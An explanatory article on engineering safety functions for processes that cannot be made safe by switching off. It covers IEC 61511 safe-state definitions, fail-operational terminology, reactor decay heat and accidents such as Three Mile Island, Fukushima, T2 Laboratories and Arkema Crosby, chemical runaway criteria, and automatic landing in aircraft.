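# Safety functions for processes with no passive safe state

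## What a safe state is, and when switching off does not reach it

A circular saw is safe a few seconds after someone unplugs it, once the blade has stopped, and nobody has to do anything more to keep it safe. Switching off is not enough to make a nuclear reactor safe. Operators can stop the chain reaction almost at once, but the fuel keeps producing heat that has to be removed for a long time afterwards.

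Most automatic protection in industry cuts the power, closes a valve or applies a brake. Engineers call the result a safe state, a condition of the process in which the risk is acceptable. "Process" here covers anything under control, from a chemical plant to a car. A passive safe state is one that persists with no power, no control and no human action. An unplugged saw is in a passive safe state. An aircraft at cruising height must land to reach one. A bank transfer that stopped after the debit and before the credit is not in one either, because the money stays missing while the computer is off.

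### The parts of a safety function

A safety function brings a process to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one specified hazard. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes one that protects a tank from overpressure. A sensor measures the pressure, and a logic solver, typically a small industrial computer, compares the reading with a fixed limit. When the pressure passes the limit, the logic solver switches a solenoid valve, which closes a shutdown valve, called the final element. This automatic action is called a trip.

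The main international standard for such systems in refineries and chemical plants is IEC 61511, issued by the International Electrotechnical Commission in 2003. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) is an identical national edition of its first part. Designers who follow the standard must specify each safety function in writing, including four basic properties. The safe state is the condition the function must bring the process to. The trip point is the measured value at which the function acts. The response time is the time allowed for reaching the safe state. The safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4, sets how reliable the function must be. In the table that Lundteigen reproduces, a level 1 function must fail less than one time in ten when it is needed, and a level 4 function less than one time in ten thousand.

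"Off" is rarely a good enough description of the safe state. The companion guidance, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2:2003* (2003), specifies the safe state by listing which flows start or stop, which valves open or close, whether each pump, compressor and agitator runs, and in what order if the order matters. Its example is the steam that heats a reboiler, a vessel that boils liquid for a distillation column. An instruction to shut off the steam is too vague for the designer, because for some heating duties it may be enough to cut the flow below 10 per cent within one minute, while other processes may need a tight seal within a few seconds.

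### The definition in IEC 61511

Clause 3.2.66 of the 2003 standard defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. The definition alone is close to circular, but the note beneath it adds two useful points.

A process may have to pass through intermediate safe states on the way from a hazardous condition to the final safe state. For example, operators shutting down a gas-fired furnace cut the fuel but keep the fans running until the fans have cleared the unburnt gas. Stopping the fuel and fans together would leave an explosive mixture inside.

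In some situations, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, "a safe state exists only so long as the process is continuously controlled". The control may have to last for a short time or indefinitely, so we can't assume that a safety function has finished once it has acted. Lundteigen lists several such processes. An aircraft's safe state is to keep flying to the nearest suitable airport, and a nuclear plant's is to keep the cooling water running. Some chemical plants have to continue until a particular reaction is complete, because stopping early could let it run away.

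The second edition of the standard, IEC (2016), keeps the definition word for word and splits the old note in two. It adds that some states are safer than others, and that a state that is safe for one safety function may increase the risk that another function is meant to control. The marked-up version of this edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), does not include the safe state in its list of significant technical changes, so the committee presumably saw these additions as clarification.

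A state is safe only relative to a hazard. An airbag's safe state in a crash is to inflate, but Lundteigen points out that inflating during ordinary driving can make the driver lose control. Where no single state is safe in every situation, she advises choosing the one that suits the most critical operating mode, though this leaves some danger in place. States that are safe individually can also be hazardous when they occur together, as when several vessels relieve their pressure into the same flare at once. The 2003 edition already required designers to identify such combinations.

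### Demands, power and time

A demand-mode function acts only when something else goes wrong. If the pressure trip on a tank fails unnoticed, the failure does no harm until the pressure rises. A continuous-mode function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, so its failure alone is enough to create the hazard. Such functions are rare in the process industries, but Lundteigen gives railway signalling and machine control as ordinary examples.

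Whether a safety function acts on demand or continuously changes how reliable its equipment has to be. Suppose a plant needs its pressure trip once in ten years, and the trip fails once in a hundred such occasions. The upset and the failure then coincide about once in a thousand years. A continuous-mode function can cause an accident by failing, without a separate upset, so to match that rate it must average a thousand years, or nearly nine million hours, between dangerous failures. A process with no passive safe state tends to need functions that meet this harder requirement. A reactor's shutdown system has to work once, when the upset occurs, but the cooling that follows has to work continuously. While the fuel is hot enough to damage itself, a loss of cooling can cause an accident without a second fault.

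In a de-energise-to-trip function, the circuit carries power in normal operation and losing it causes the trip, so a cut cable stops the plant immediately. An energise-to-trip function, such as a fire pump with an electric motor, normally carries no power and needs it to act. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance warns that people can disable such a function by accident without noticing, for instance while they work on nearby wiring. The fault may stay hidden until the function is needed, for example in a fire, so the IEC attaches extra design rules to functions that need power to act.

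Every safety function also works against a deadline. The process safety time is the time from a fault or upset to the harmful event if nothing is done. IEC treats it as a property of the process alone, which no improvement to the computer can lengthen. The function has to detect the trouble, act, and allow for the delay before the process responds (a hot vessel does not cool the instant its heater goes off):

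detection time + action time + process lag < process safety time

The clock starts at the fault, so some of the available time has already gone when the measured value crosses the trip point.

A point of no return is a point in a sequence after which going on is safer than going back. In the chemical reaction that must run to completion, the operator can stop the feed early on and lose only the batch, but stopping it later could cause the runaway that the safety function exists to prevent. A pressure sensor cannot distinguish the two situations if the pressure is the same in both, so the logic solver also needs an input showing how far the sequence has progressed.

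### Conflicting senses of "fail-operational"

Engineers describe equipment for such processes with terms that begin with "fail-", but they do not agree on what the terms mean. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the literature on cars and found more than twenty publications on automated vehicles that used the terms without defining them. The main automotive safety standards did not define them either.

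Authors who did define "fail-operational" disagreed on whether the system should continue normal operation after a fault or prepare to stop. Some meant a system that abandons normal operation and works only until it has reached a defined state, which they mostly called the safe state. Several of these authors required a core of the function to survive until then, and one publication required all of it. Others meant a system that continues normal operation with its full function, without moving towards any such state. Definitions varied as widely outside the car industry. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz required only a minimal level of service after a failure, while Blanke and colleagues, writing on fault-tolerant control, allowed no change in objectives or performance after any single failure. If a contract specifies "fail-operational", a supplier might build steering that lasts until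 the car has pulled over, while the manufacturer expects it to last the whole journey.

Stolte and colleagues propose five terms in place of this. For a combination of faults f, they set a value o(f) to 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified function, to 0 if it is in a safe state without providing the function, and to −1 otherwise. When the system still provides the function, they compare its available performance with its nominal performance, which is the performance they expect without faults.

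| Term | Fault present | o(f) | Function and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | 1 | Function at nominal performance or better |
| Fail-operational | Yes | 1 | Function at nominal performance or better |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | 1 | Function below nominal performance |
| Fail-safe | Yes | 0 | Function ceases, safe state holds |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | −1 | No safe state |

The "limp home" mode of a car engine, which lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed, is fail-degraded under this scheme. Many earlier authors would have called it fail-operational.

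The terms apply to a system together with a particular set of faults. A designer can call a whole system fail-operational only if they know every combination of faults that can occur in it and the design covers them all, which Stolte and colleagues admit is hard to achieve. The scheme also has a gap for processes without a passive safe state, because none of the five definitions specifies how long the function must last. Backup steering that works for ten seconds and backup steering that works for years both count as fail-operational, unless the designer has written the duration into the specified function.

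### Why the safe state belongs to the process

The same paper gives the example of an electronic steering system in which two motors, A and B, push the same steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, a built-in mechanism makes it go slack, so it neither steers nor resists motor B. This makes motor A fail-safe. If motor B can supply the full steering force alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. It follows from the definitions that if motor B were too weak to steer the car safely, the system would be fail-unsafe, even though motor A is fail-safe.

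A component can reach its own safe state and leave the process in danger. Stolte and colleagues credit Kopetz with the general rule that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it. Lundteigen also distinguishes the safe state of the protected equipment from that of the safety device, and derives the device's safe state from the equipment's. A spring can force a valve into position when the power fails, but someone has to choose the position. A fuel valve should normally spring shut, and a valve on a cooling line should normally spring open. A spring cannot keep a pump running. Where a device cannot reach the required state unaided, designers have to add batteries, stored pressure or a second means of communication.

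In the most severe emergencies on an offshore oil platform, according to Lundteigen, the emergency shutdown system cuts the main power and later disconnects even the batteries, because any live circuit might ignite escaping gas. This deliberately leaves the platform with no electricity at all. By contrast, a reactor that depends on electric pumps would lose its cooling without power.

It is easy to mistake a halted computer for a safe one, because it looks orderly. Engineers call a component fail-silent if it produces no output after a failure. Stolte and colleagues leave the term out of their scheme, partly because when a system has to be active all the time, a sudden absence of output is a signal to whatever depends on it. For example, it may act as a command to a steering motor to apply no force. The same problem arises with an AI agent, a program in which an AI model carries out a task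 step by step. Halting the model prevents the next step but leaves a payment or software release half-finished.

### Three kinds of answer

When a process has no passive safe state, spare computers, pumps or power supplies can keep the function going after a failure. The function may have to continue indefinitely, or only until the process reaches a state where it can stop safely. An aircraft in flight has no real alternative. The method is expensive, and it works only if the spares do not fail from the same cause as the parts they replace.

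Other processes allow a staged shutdown, which moves through intermediate safe states in a fixed order, like the furnace whose fans keep running after the flame is out. Each intermediate state has to hold long enough for the next step to take effect. The equipment that carries out the sequence has to keep working through whatever prompted the shutdown, because a shutdown that fails halfway may leave the process in a worse state than no shutdown at all.

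A safety function can also act before anything has failed, keeping the process within reach of a passively safe state. A careful driver does this in fog by driving slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see. In an automatic system, a backup controller takes over when the process nears the edge of the region from which it can still stop safely. Designers have to work out in advance where that edge lies, and staying inside it reduces performance somewhat in normal operation.

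## Reactors that must be cooled after they are stopped, from the 1950s

Nuclear and chemical reactors can both keep producing heat after operators have shut down everything they can. In a nuclear reactor, heat production declines along a known curve, and the difficulty is removing the heat for weeks or longer. Heat production in a chemical reactor can increase, and operators may have ten minutes to respond.

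### Decay heat

A nuclear reactor splits heavy atoms such as uranium into lighter ones, called fission products, many of which are radioactive. Control rods stop the splitting by absorbing neutrons, but nothing can stop the fission products from decaying, which releases energy known as decay heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* explains that the amount depends on how the reactor ran before shutdown, because that determines how much radioactive material is in the fuel. While the reactor is running, decay heat makes up less than about 7 per cent of its total heat, according to ISO (2022), the current international standard for calculating decay heat.

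Fission also takes time to die away, because some fission products release neutrons late. In an example from *Nuclear Safety*, a set of Brigham Young University lecture notes, the fission rate drops almost at once to about 6 per cent of its former level and is still near 2 per cent after 100 seconds. After that, decay heat increasingly dominates.

The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published an approximation for decay heat in 1948 that engineers still use for quick estimates. In the form that BYU teaches, it is:

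P / P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. A later calculation, *Energy Release from the Decay of Fission Products*, gave lower values than Way and Wigner's detailed predictions at every decay time from 100 seconds to about three years, but agreed satisfactorily with their rule of thumb.

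For a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat and has run for a year, t is 3,600 one hour after shutdown, and the two terms in the bracket are 0.194 and 0.032. Their difference multiplied by 0.066 is 0.0107, so the reactor still produces about 1 per cent of full power. The table gives the same calculation for other times, with the amount of water the heat would boil away if the water were already at 100 °C. Boiling away a kilogram takes about 2.26 megajoules.

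| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water boiled per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 119 MW | 190 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW | 51 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 14 MW | 23 tonnes |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW | 12 tonnes |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4 MW | 7 tonnes |

Some textbooks use a coefficient nearer 0.062, which gives 30 MW after an hour and 13 MW after a day. Either way, the reactor boils roughly 700 tonnes of water in the first day. The heat falls by more than half between the first hour and the end of the first day, but takes most of the following week to halve again.

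### How emergency core cooling became a requirement

The power reactors of the 1950s were small. To protect the public if the fuel melted, their designers relied mainly on distance from populated areas and on the containment, a strong airtight building around the reactor. By the mid-1960s American utilities were ordering much larger reactors, with correspondingly more decay heat. In 1967 a task force of the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that nobody could count on a containment to hold the molten core of such a plant. The Commission therefore had to make sure that the fuel did not melt, and licences came to depend on emergency core cooling.

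Experiments soon raised doubts about whether emergency cooling would work. In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho simulated a broken pipe on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. Steam rushing towards the break carried most of the emergency water out of the vessel before it reached the heaters. The US Atomic Energy Commission issued interim rules in 1971, held public hearings that ran into 1973, and adopted final rules at the end of that year.

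Those rules limit the temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, to about 1,200 °C, and its oxidation to 17 per cent of its thickness. BYU teaches both figures as safety margins today. The cladding is a zirconium alloy, which reacts with hot steam and produces hydrogen and more heat. Much above the temperature limit, this reaction can heat the metal faster than the emergency water cools it.

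The cooling works in steps. If a leak lowers the pressure, high-pressure pumps inject water. If the water level keeps falling, relief valves open to bring the pressure down quickly, and low-pressure pumps with a larger supply take over. Diesel generators and batteries provide the power.

American design rules require the cooling to work with any single component out of action, and on either grid power or the plant's own power. They did not originally require it to work after the loss of both power sources, which is called a station blackout. BYU lists a station blackout among accidents beyond the design basis, the set of accidents that designers must show the plant can withstand. In 1988 the US regulator added a rule requiring plants to survive a blackout for a limited time, usually four or eight hours.

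### Three Mile Island, 1979

The first severe accident at a large commercial power reactor happened with electricity available and the emergency pumps in working order. Early on 28 March 1979, pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The control rods dropped within seconds and ended the chain reaction. A relief valve that had opened to let off pressure stuck open, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor.

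The high-pressure injection pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident, but the operators then cut the flow back. Their instruments showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that controls its pressure, and they had been trained never to let that tank fill completely. Steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the tank while the core became uncovered. No instrument measured the water level in the core. A lamp on the control panel suggested the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

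The operators did not isolate the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also put much of the blame on the operators' training, the control room, and the industry for ignoring earlier warnings.

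Operators are a weak element in a safety function that has to continue for hours. In its guidance on control systems, Britain's Health and Safety Executive assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action about one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. At Three Mile Island, operators reversed an automatic action that was correct. They have less opportunity to reverse a trip that only has to act once.

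### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on the coast of Japan. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators powered the cooling equipment. The operators lost the use of that equipment when a tsunami arrived less than an hour later.

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, water rose above both the main electrical switchgear and the backup generators. Three reactor cores overheated and melted, their containments leaked, and hydrogen exploded. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated the accident, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby Following Hurricane Harvey* (2018) draws on its findings for comparison with a flooded chemical plant.

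The flood disabled three of the plant's four layers of protection at once. Planners had assumed that a nuclear plant would never lose all its electricity for long. They had also used historical records to estimate the highest wave at about 3 metres, but the actual waves were above 9 metres. In 2009 a reassessment raised the estimate to about 6 metres. In response, the company lifted the motors of some pumps but left the generators where they were.

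Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam rose from the reactor into pipes inside a tank of water, condensed there, and ran back down by gravity. The Japanese government's investigation committee found that this system had largely failed because of a feature meant to be fail-safe. A broken pipe outside the containment could release radioactive steam, so the designers had made the system's valves close when the leak detection circuit lost power. The flood cut that power and the valves closed, although no pipe had broken, so the system could no longer remove much decay heat. The operators had also closed a valve by hand shortly before the wave arrived, because the reactor was cooling faster than their procedures allowed.

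Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by the reactors' own steam. The pump at Unit 2 ran for nearly three days without electrical control, much longer than it was designed to. Workers could not set up another source of cooling before it stopped. The flood had also disabled many of the instruments they needed to estimate how much time they had.

### Passive cooling and its time limit

Newer designs cool the stopped reactor with gravity, natural circulation and evaporation instead of the pumps that older plants use. The best-known is the AP1000, an American reactor from Westinghouse with a thermal power of about 3,400 MW. If it loses power, valves open and hot water from the reactor circulates through a heat exchanger in a large tank inside the containment. The water in the tank eventually boils, and the steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment and drains back. Water from another tank,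 on the roof, runs down the outside of the containment and carries the heat away as it evaporates.

Westinghouse designed this to work for 72 hours with no operator action and no alternating current from the grid or diesel generators. Some valves have to move at the start, using energy from batteries, stored pressure or springs. Once they have moved, the cooling needs no power.

This period ends when the water in the roof tank runs out after three days. The 3,000 MW reactor in the earlier example would still be producing about 10 MW of heat, so someone would have to refill the tank. The AP1000 has more water on site, with small pumps and generators to deliver it, which extends the period to about a week. After that the plant needs help from outside. Passive cooling of this kind therefore lengthens the process safety time from hours to days, but it does not put the reactor in a passive safe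 state. The extra time may be enough for people to bring in pumps and fuel if the roads are open.

A small enough reactor may not need the refill. NuScale, another American company, places its reactor modules in a shared pool below ground. The company calculates that by the time the pool has boiled away, the surrounding air can remove the remaining decay heat. This is partly because a small reactor has more surface area per megawatt.

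### How a chemical reaction runs away

Many chemical reactions release heat, and most go faster when they are hotter. The heat production of a batch grows roughly exponentially with temperature. A cooling jacket, a hollow wall with water flowing through it, removes heat in proportion to the difference between the temperature of the batch and that of the water:

heat removal = U × A × (T − Tc)

U measures how easily heat passes through the wall, A is the wall's area, T is the batch temperature and Tc is the coolant temperature.

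Suppose a batch is at 80 °C, the water in its cooling jacket is at 40 °C, and the reaction has an activation energy (a measure of how strongly its speed depends on temperature) of 100 kJ/mol. If the batch warms by 10 °C, the jacket removes 25 per cent more heat, but the reaction produces about two and a half times as much. If it warms by 20 °C, heat removal rises by half and production more than sixfold. Small disturbances correct themselves as long as the jacket has capacity to spare. Above a certain temperature, heat production exceeds removal and the batch enters what chemists call thermal runaway, in which the gap widens until the reactants run out or the vessel fails.

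Large vessels are more vulnerable because heat production depends on volume and heat removal depends on surface area. A 9,300-litre vessel has about 1/21 as much surface area per litre as a one-litre flask of the same shape, so a reaction that needs no cooling in the laboratory may need a great deal in the plant.

Three quantities describe what happens if the cooling fails. The first, the adiabatic temperature rise, is how much the mixture would warm if the reaction ran to completion and no heat escaped. It equals the energy released per kilogram divided by the specific heat capacity, which is the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. A reaction that releases 400 kJ/kg in a mixture with a heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg K) has a rise of 200 K.

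The maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, or MTSR, is the temperature that the batch would reach after a cooling failure through the intended reaction alone. It depends on how much reactant is still waiting to react:

MTSR = process temperature + unreacted fraction × adiabatic temperature rise

If the cooling fails at 80 °C with half the reactant unreacted, the batch reaches 80 + 0.5 × 200 = 180 °C. The main danger is that many substances stable at 80 °C decompose at 180 °C, releasing more heat and often gas.

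The time to maximum rate is how long a decomposition takes to reach its peak, starting from a given temperature with no heat escaping. A common estimate is:

time to maximum rate = c × R × T₀² / (q₀ × E)

Here c is the heat capacity, R is the gas constant, T₀ is the starting temperature in kelvin, q₀ is the heat output at that temperature and E is the activation energy. If the decomposing mixture gives off 10 watts per kilogram at 180 °C and the activation energy is 100 kJ/mol, the operators have about 57 minutes. At 127 °C they would have about 24 hours.

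### Stoessel's criticality classes

In 1993 the Swiss process safety specialist Francis Stoessel used these quantities to define five criticality classes, which are unrelated to criticality in a nuclear reactor. The class depends on how the process temperature and the MTSR compare with two limits. The first, usually written TD24, is the temperature at which the time to maximum rate is 24 hours. The second is the maximum technical temperature (MTT), which is the boiling point in an open vessel and the temperature at which the pressure reaches the relief device's setting in a closed one.

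| Class | Temperatures, lowest to highest | What a cooling failure leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process, MTSR, MTT, TD24 | The batch neither boils nor decomposes |
| 2 | Process, MTSR, TD24, MTT | The same, but boiling would come too late to help if the batch stayed hot for a long time |
| 3 | Process, MTT, MTSR, TD24 | The batch boils, but the synthesis cannot heat it enough to decompose |
| 4 | Process, MTT, TD24, MTSR | Boiling can hold the batch below decomposition if the condenser or vent can cope |
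| 5 | Process, TD24, then MTSR and MTT in either order | The synthesis heats the batch into decomposition before boiling can stop it |

The batch in the example has an MTSR of 180 °C and a TD24 of 127 °C. In a solvent that boils at 110 °C it is in class 4, because evaporation can absorb the heat before the batch reaches TD24. In a solvent that boils at 150 °C it is in class 5, although the reaction releases the same energy. A stopped batch in class 1 or 2 is close to a passive safe state, at least for a day or so, while safety in class 5 depends on quick intervention.

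The accuracy of the classification depends on its data. A chemist who has not measured the decomposition does not know the TD24 and may place a class 5 process in class 1.

### Emergency responses, and designs that remove the need for them

Engineers can stop a runaway in several ways after normal cooling fails. The methods differ in what they depend on and how late they can start.

| Response | What it needs | Limit on time |
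|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling | A second supply of coolant, and usually a working stirrer to bring heat to the wall | Works only while heat removal can still exceed production |
| Inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction | Stored pressure to inject it, and a way to mix it in | Must spread through the batch before the rate climbs; many reactions have no inhibitor |
| Quench, flooding the batch with cold liquid | Gravity or stored pressure, and free space in the vessel | Must deliver a large volume within minutes |
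| Dumping the batch into a tank of cold liquid | Gravity, a drain valve that opens, and a tank kept ready | The vessel must drain before pressure or thickening prevents it |
| Venting through a disc that bursts at a set pressure | No power, but a wide enough pipe and a safe place for the discharge | Must open while the reaction is slow enough for the vent to keep up |

Quenching the batch in the example with an equal mass of solvent at 20 °C, with the same heat capacity, would cool it from 180 °C to 100 °C. The vessel must start less than half full to leave room for the solvent, so this protection halves the output of every batch. Inhibitors take up little space, but they do little if they float unmixed on top of the batch, and a power cut that stops the cooling pump often stops the stirrer too.

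HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as isolating a plant or removing its power, from active ones that need continued effort, such as emergency cooling or injecting an inhibitor. Active measures depend heavily on utilities like electricity, compressed air and cooling water, so HSE counts those utilities as part of the protective system and expects them to be as reliable as the rest of it. It also warns that active measures may be especially vulnerable to common mode failure, in which one cause disables several things at once.

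The alternative is to reduce the hazard itself. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for this in the late 1970s under the slogan "what you don't have, can't leak", and the approach became known as inherently safer design. For a reaction that releases a lot of heat, the usual method is to put one reactant in the vessel and feed in the other slowly, so that it reacts almost as soon as it arrives. If only 5 per cent is unreacted when the cooling fails, the MTSR in the example falls from 180 °C to 90 °C. The safety function then only has to stop the feed, which a spring-loaded valve can do when the power fails. This gives the process a passive safe state that the original batch did not have.

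Slow feeding can fail if the vessel is too cold or the stirrer has stopped, because the new reactant accumulates without reacting and later warming makes it all react at once. An operator can cause this by cooling the vessel in response to a worrying temperature while leaving the feed on. The trip must therefore stop the feed when the temperature is too low or too high, and whenever the stirrer fails. Slow feeding also lengthens production and does not suit reactions too slow to consume the reactant at a reasonable feed rate.

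### T2 Laboratories, 2007

T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a single 9,300-litre reactor. On 19 December 2007 the reactor exploded with the force of about 640 kg of TNT. It killed four people and injured 32, most of them at neighbouring businesses.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reconstructs the events. In the first step, workers loaded all the ingredients, including blocks of sodium metal, before heating the reactor. The procedure called for the operator to turn off the heating at about 149 °C, because the reaction was by then heating itself, and to start the cooling at about 182 °C. A single pipe fed city water into a jacket around the reactor, where it boiled and left as steam through an open vent. At 1.23 p.m. the operator had a colleague telephone the owners to report a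 cooling problem, and ten minutes later the reactor burst.

The Board could not determine which part had failed. A stuck supply valve, an open drain valve, a blocked pipe, a wrong temperature reading or mineral scale in the jacket could each have caused the failure. The drain valve had failed at least once before, and T2 ran cooling components until they broke. The company had no emergency cooling. The site had a second source of water, but the operator could not bring it into use quickly. An earlier version of the procedures had told operators to fully open the supply valve and a bypass if cooling failed, but the version in force that day gave no instructions for a cooling failure.

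The investigators ran T2's recipe in sealed test cells without cooling and found a second reaction. Above 199 °C, the sodium reacted with the solvent, and the temperature rose by 1,300 °C per minute until the cells burst. Under the normal procedure, cooling started only 17 °C below this temperature. One of the owners, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches without discovering the second reaction. He used a one-litre flask, which needed no cooling, and his tests never went above 193 °C.

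The plant also had a relief disc set to burst at about 28 bar. T2 had sized it for the hydrogen given off in normal production and did not know what else it would have to handle. The Board calculated that a disc of any size set at that pressure was unlikely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun. The same disc, which needed no power, would probably have prevented the explosion if it had been set at about 5 bar, because it would have opened during the first reaction and let the liquids boil off, taking heat and reactants with them. In Stoessel's terms, T2 was running a class 5 process, and a lower relief setting would have reduced the MTT.

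T2 had warnings when three of its first ten full-scale batches heated up unexpectedly, and each time the company adjusted the recipe and carried on. At the 42nd batch it increased the batch size by a third, with no record of any new safety analysis. The reactor exploded during the 175th batch. The earlier successful batches were weak evidence of safety because the cooling had worked in nearly all of them.

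### Arkema Crosby, 2017

The chemical company Arkema had far more protection at its plant in Crosby, Texas, and several days to use it. The plant made organic peroxides, unstable compounds that plastics manufacturers use to start reactions. The peroxides decompose slowly at any temperature, but above a threshold that depends on the compound and its packaging, they generate heat faster than it can escape. For 11 of the products on site, this threshold was between −5 and 45 °C, so Arkema kept about 166 tonnes of them in seven refrigerated warehouses.

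Arkema stopped production on 25 August 2017 as Hurricane Harvey approached, but the stored peroxides still needed refrigeration. The site had spare refrigeration units, emergency generators, a tank of liquid nitrogen for cooling without electricity, and refrigerated trailers with their own fuel. A crew of 12 stayed behind. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board established the order in which the crew lost these protections.

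| Date and time | What the site lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August, by early afternoon | Refrigeration in three warehouses | The crew cut the power before the water reached it |
| 27 August, by night | Refrigeration in three more, and some generators | The crew switched them off for the same reason |
| 28 August, about 2 a.m. | Grid power | Water reached the main transformers |
| 28 August, by about 5 a.m. | The last two generators | One flooded, and the crew shut down the other |
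| 28 August, morning | Liquid nitrogen cooling | Water covered the pipe connections |
| 28 August, during the day | Forklifts, trucks and two empty trailers | Water entered electrical parts and fuel tanks |
| By 29 August | Cooling in three loaded trailers, probably | High water |

The crew moved the peroxides into nine trailers as the warehouses failed. They carried the last 2,160 containers by hand in the dark and finished around midnight on 28 August. Six trailers stood on higher ground. The other three, which held more than 4,000 containers, sat in the flood because the trucks that could have moved them no longer worked. Rescuers evacuated the crew the next day. One trailer caught fire on 31 August and two more the following afternoon. Twenty-one people sought medical attention after breathing the fumes, and about 200 residents could not return home for a week.

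Arkema's backups all stood on the same low ground. They had looked independent because Arkema had chosen them with a power cut in mind. The generators could take over if the grid failed, and the nitrogen did not need electricity. The base of one generator was about 60 cm above the ground, and the water rose to more than 1.5 metres in places. On 27 August, a supervisor with almost 40 years' experience at the plant had raised the nitrogen connections by about 30 cm, which he thought would be well above any flood, but they were under water by the next morning.

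Arkema's safety analysis for the warehouses did not mention flooding. Long-serving employees could not remember flooding deeper than about 60 cm. The company's insurer had reported the flood risk in 2016, but the plant's staff, apart from a former manager, seemed unaware of it. However, Harvey exceeded the level that planners expect once in 500 years, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought the safeguards would probably have withstood a once-in-100-years flood. The Board's *Status Change Summary* records its recommendation that Arkema set company-wide requirements for critical safeguards, such as backup power, to work in extreme weather.

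The six trailers on higher ground did not catch fire, and their refrigeration was probably still running days later. They were the same kind of equipment as the three that burned, and a full tank of fuel lasted more than a week. Emergency officials nevertheless decided to burn them on 3 September to end the hazard, because they could not tell whether the trailers were still in a safe state. The sensors measured the air in the trailers and not the peroxides, nobody knew exactly which products each trailer held, and no one could safely open the doors to check.

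## Aircraft that must go on flying after a failure, from the 1960s

An airliner reaches a passive safe state only by landing, so the pilots or the autopilot must keep controlling it until then. For most of a flight, the pilots can fly by hand if the autopilot fails. In thick fog, they cannot take over in the last seconds of a landing because they cannot see the runway. Engineers who wanted aircraft to land automatically in fog therefore had to build an autopilot that would keep working after part of it had failed.

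### Automatic landing

The early work in Britain was partly military, because the Royal Air Force needed its nuclear bombers to land in any weather. *The development of Automatic Landing*, a history posted on a pilots' forum, dates a fully automatic approach and landing by a Varsity training aircraft to 11 November 1954. Part of the technique was first used with airline passengers on 10 June 1965, when a British European Airways Trident carrying 80 passengers landed at London Heathrow. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a notice in an engineering journal, called it an "Autoflare" landing. The autopilot performed the flare, raising the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent, while the pilot kept the aircraft lined up with the runway.

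Britain's Air Registration Board wanted automatic landing to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, roughly a tenth of the rate for manual landings. No single autopilot of the time was reliable enough.

Regulators still classify landing systems by what happens after a failure. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018), a system is fail-passive if a failure causes no significant change in the aircraft's path or attitude. The autopilot may stop, and the pilots then land by hand or go around, which means climbing away to try again or divert. They need to see the runway to land, so they must normally have it in view by a decision height of at least 50 feet.

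A fail-operational landing system can lose any single component and still complete the landing. It keeps working until touchdown or, if it also steers on the ground, until the aircraft has slowed down on the runway. The FAA allows aircraft with such a system to land when pilots can see as little as 300 feet along the runway. At 140 knots an aircraft covers that distance in about 1.3 seconds, which is too little time for a pilot to take over and correct an error.

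### The alert height

Pilots using a fail-operational landing system go around if a redundant part fails above the alert height, and continue the landing on the remaining channels if it fails below. Airlines set the alert height at 200 feet or lower, and typically no lower than 50 feet.

The rule works because a channel is unlikely to fail in the short time that remains. An aircraft descending at about 12 feet per second takes 17 seconds to descend 200 feet. A channel that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has about a one in two million chance of failing in that time. A go-around from very low height is also risky, since the engines need time to produce full thrust and the aircraft may touch the runway before it climbs.

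Below the alert height, the loss of one channel is no longer a good enough reason to go around, but pilots can still do so if they have to. The FAA requires the aircraft to be able to go around from any height down to touchdown, after any failure that is not extremely improbable.

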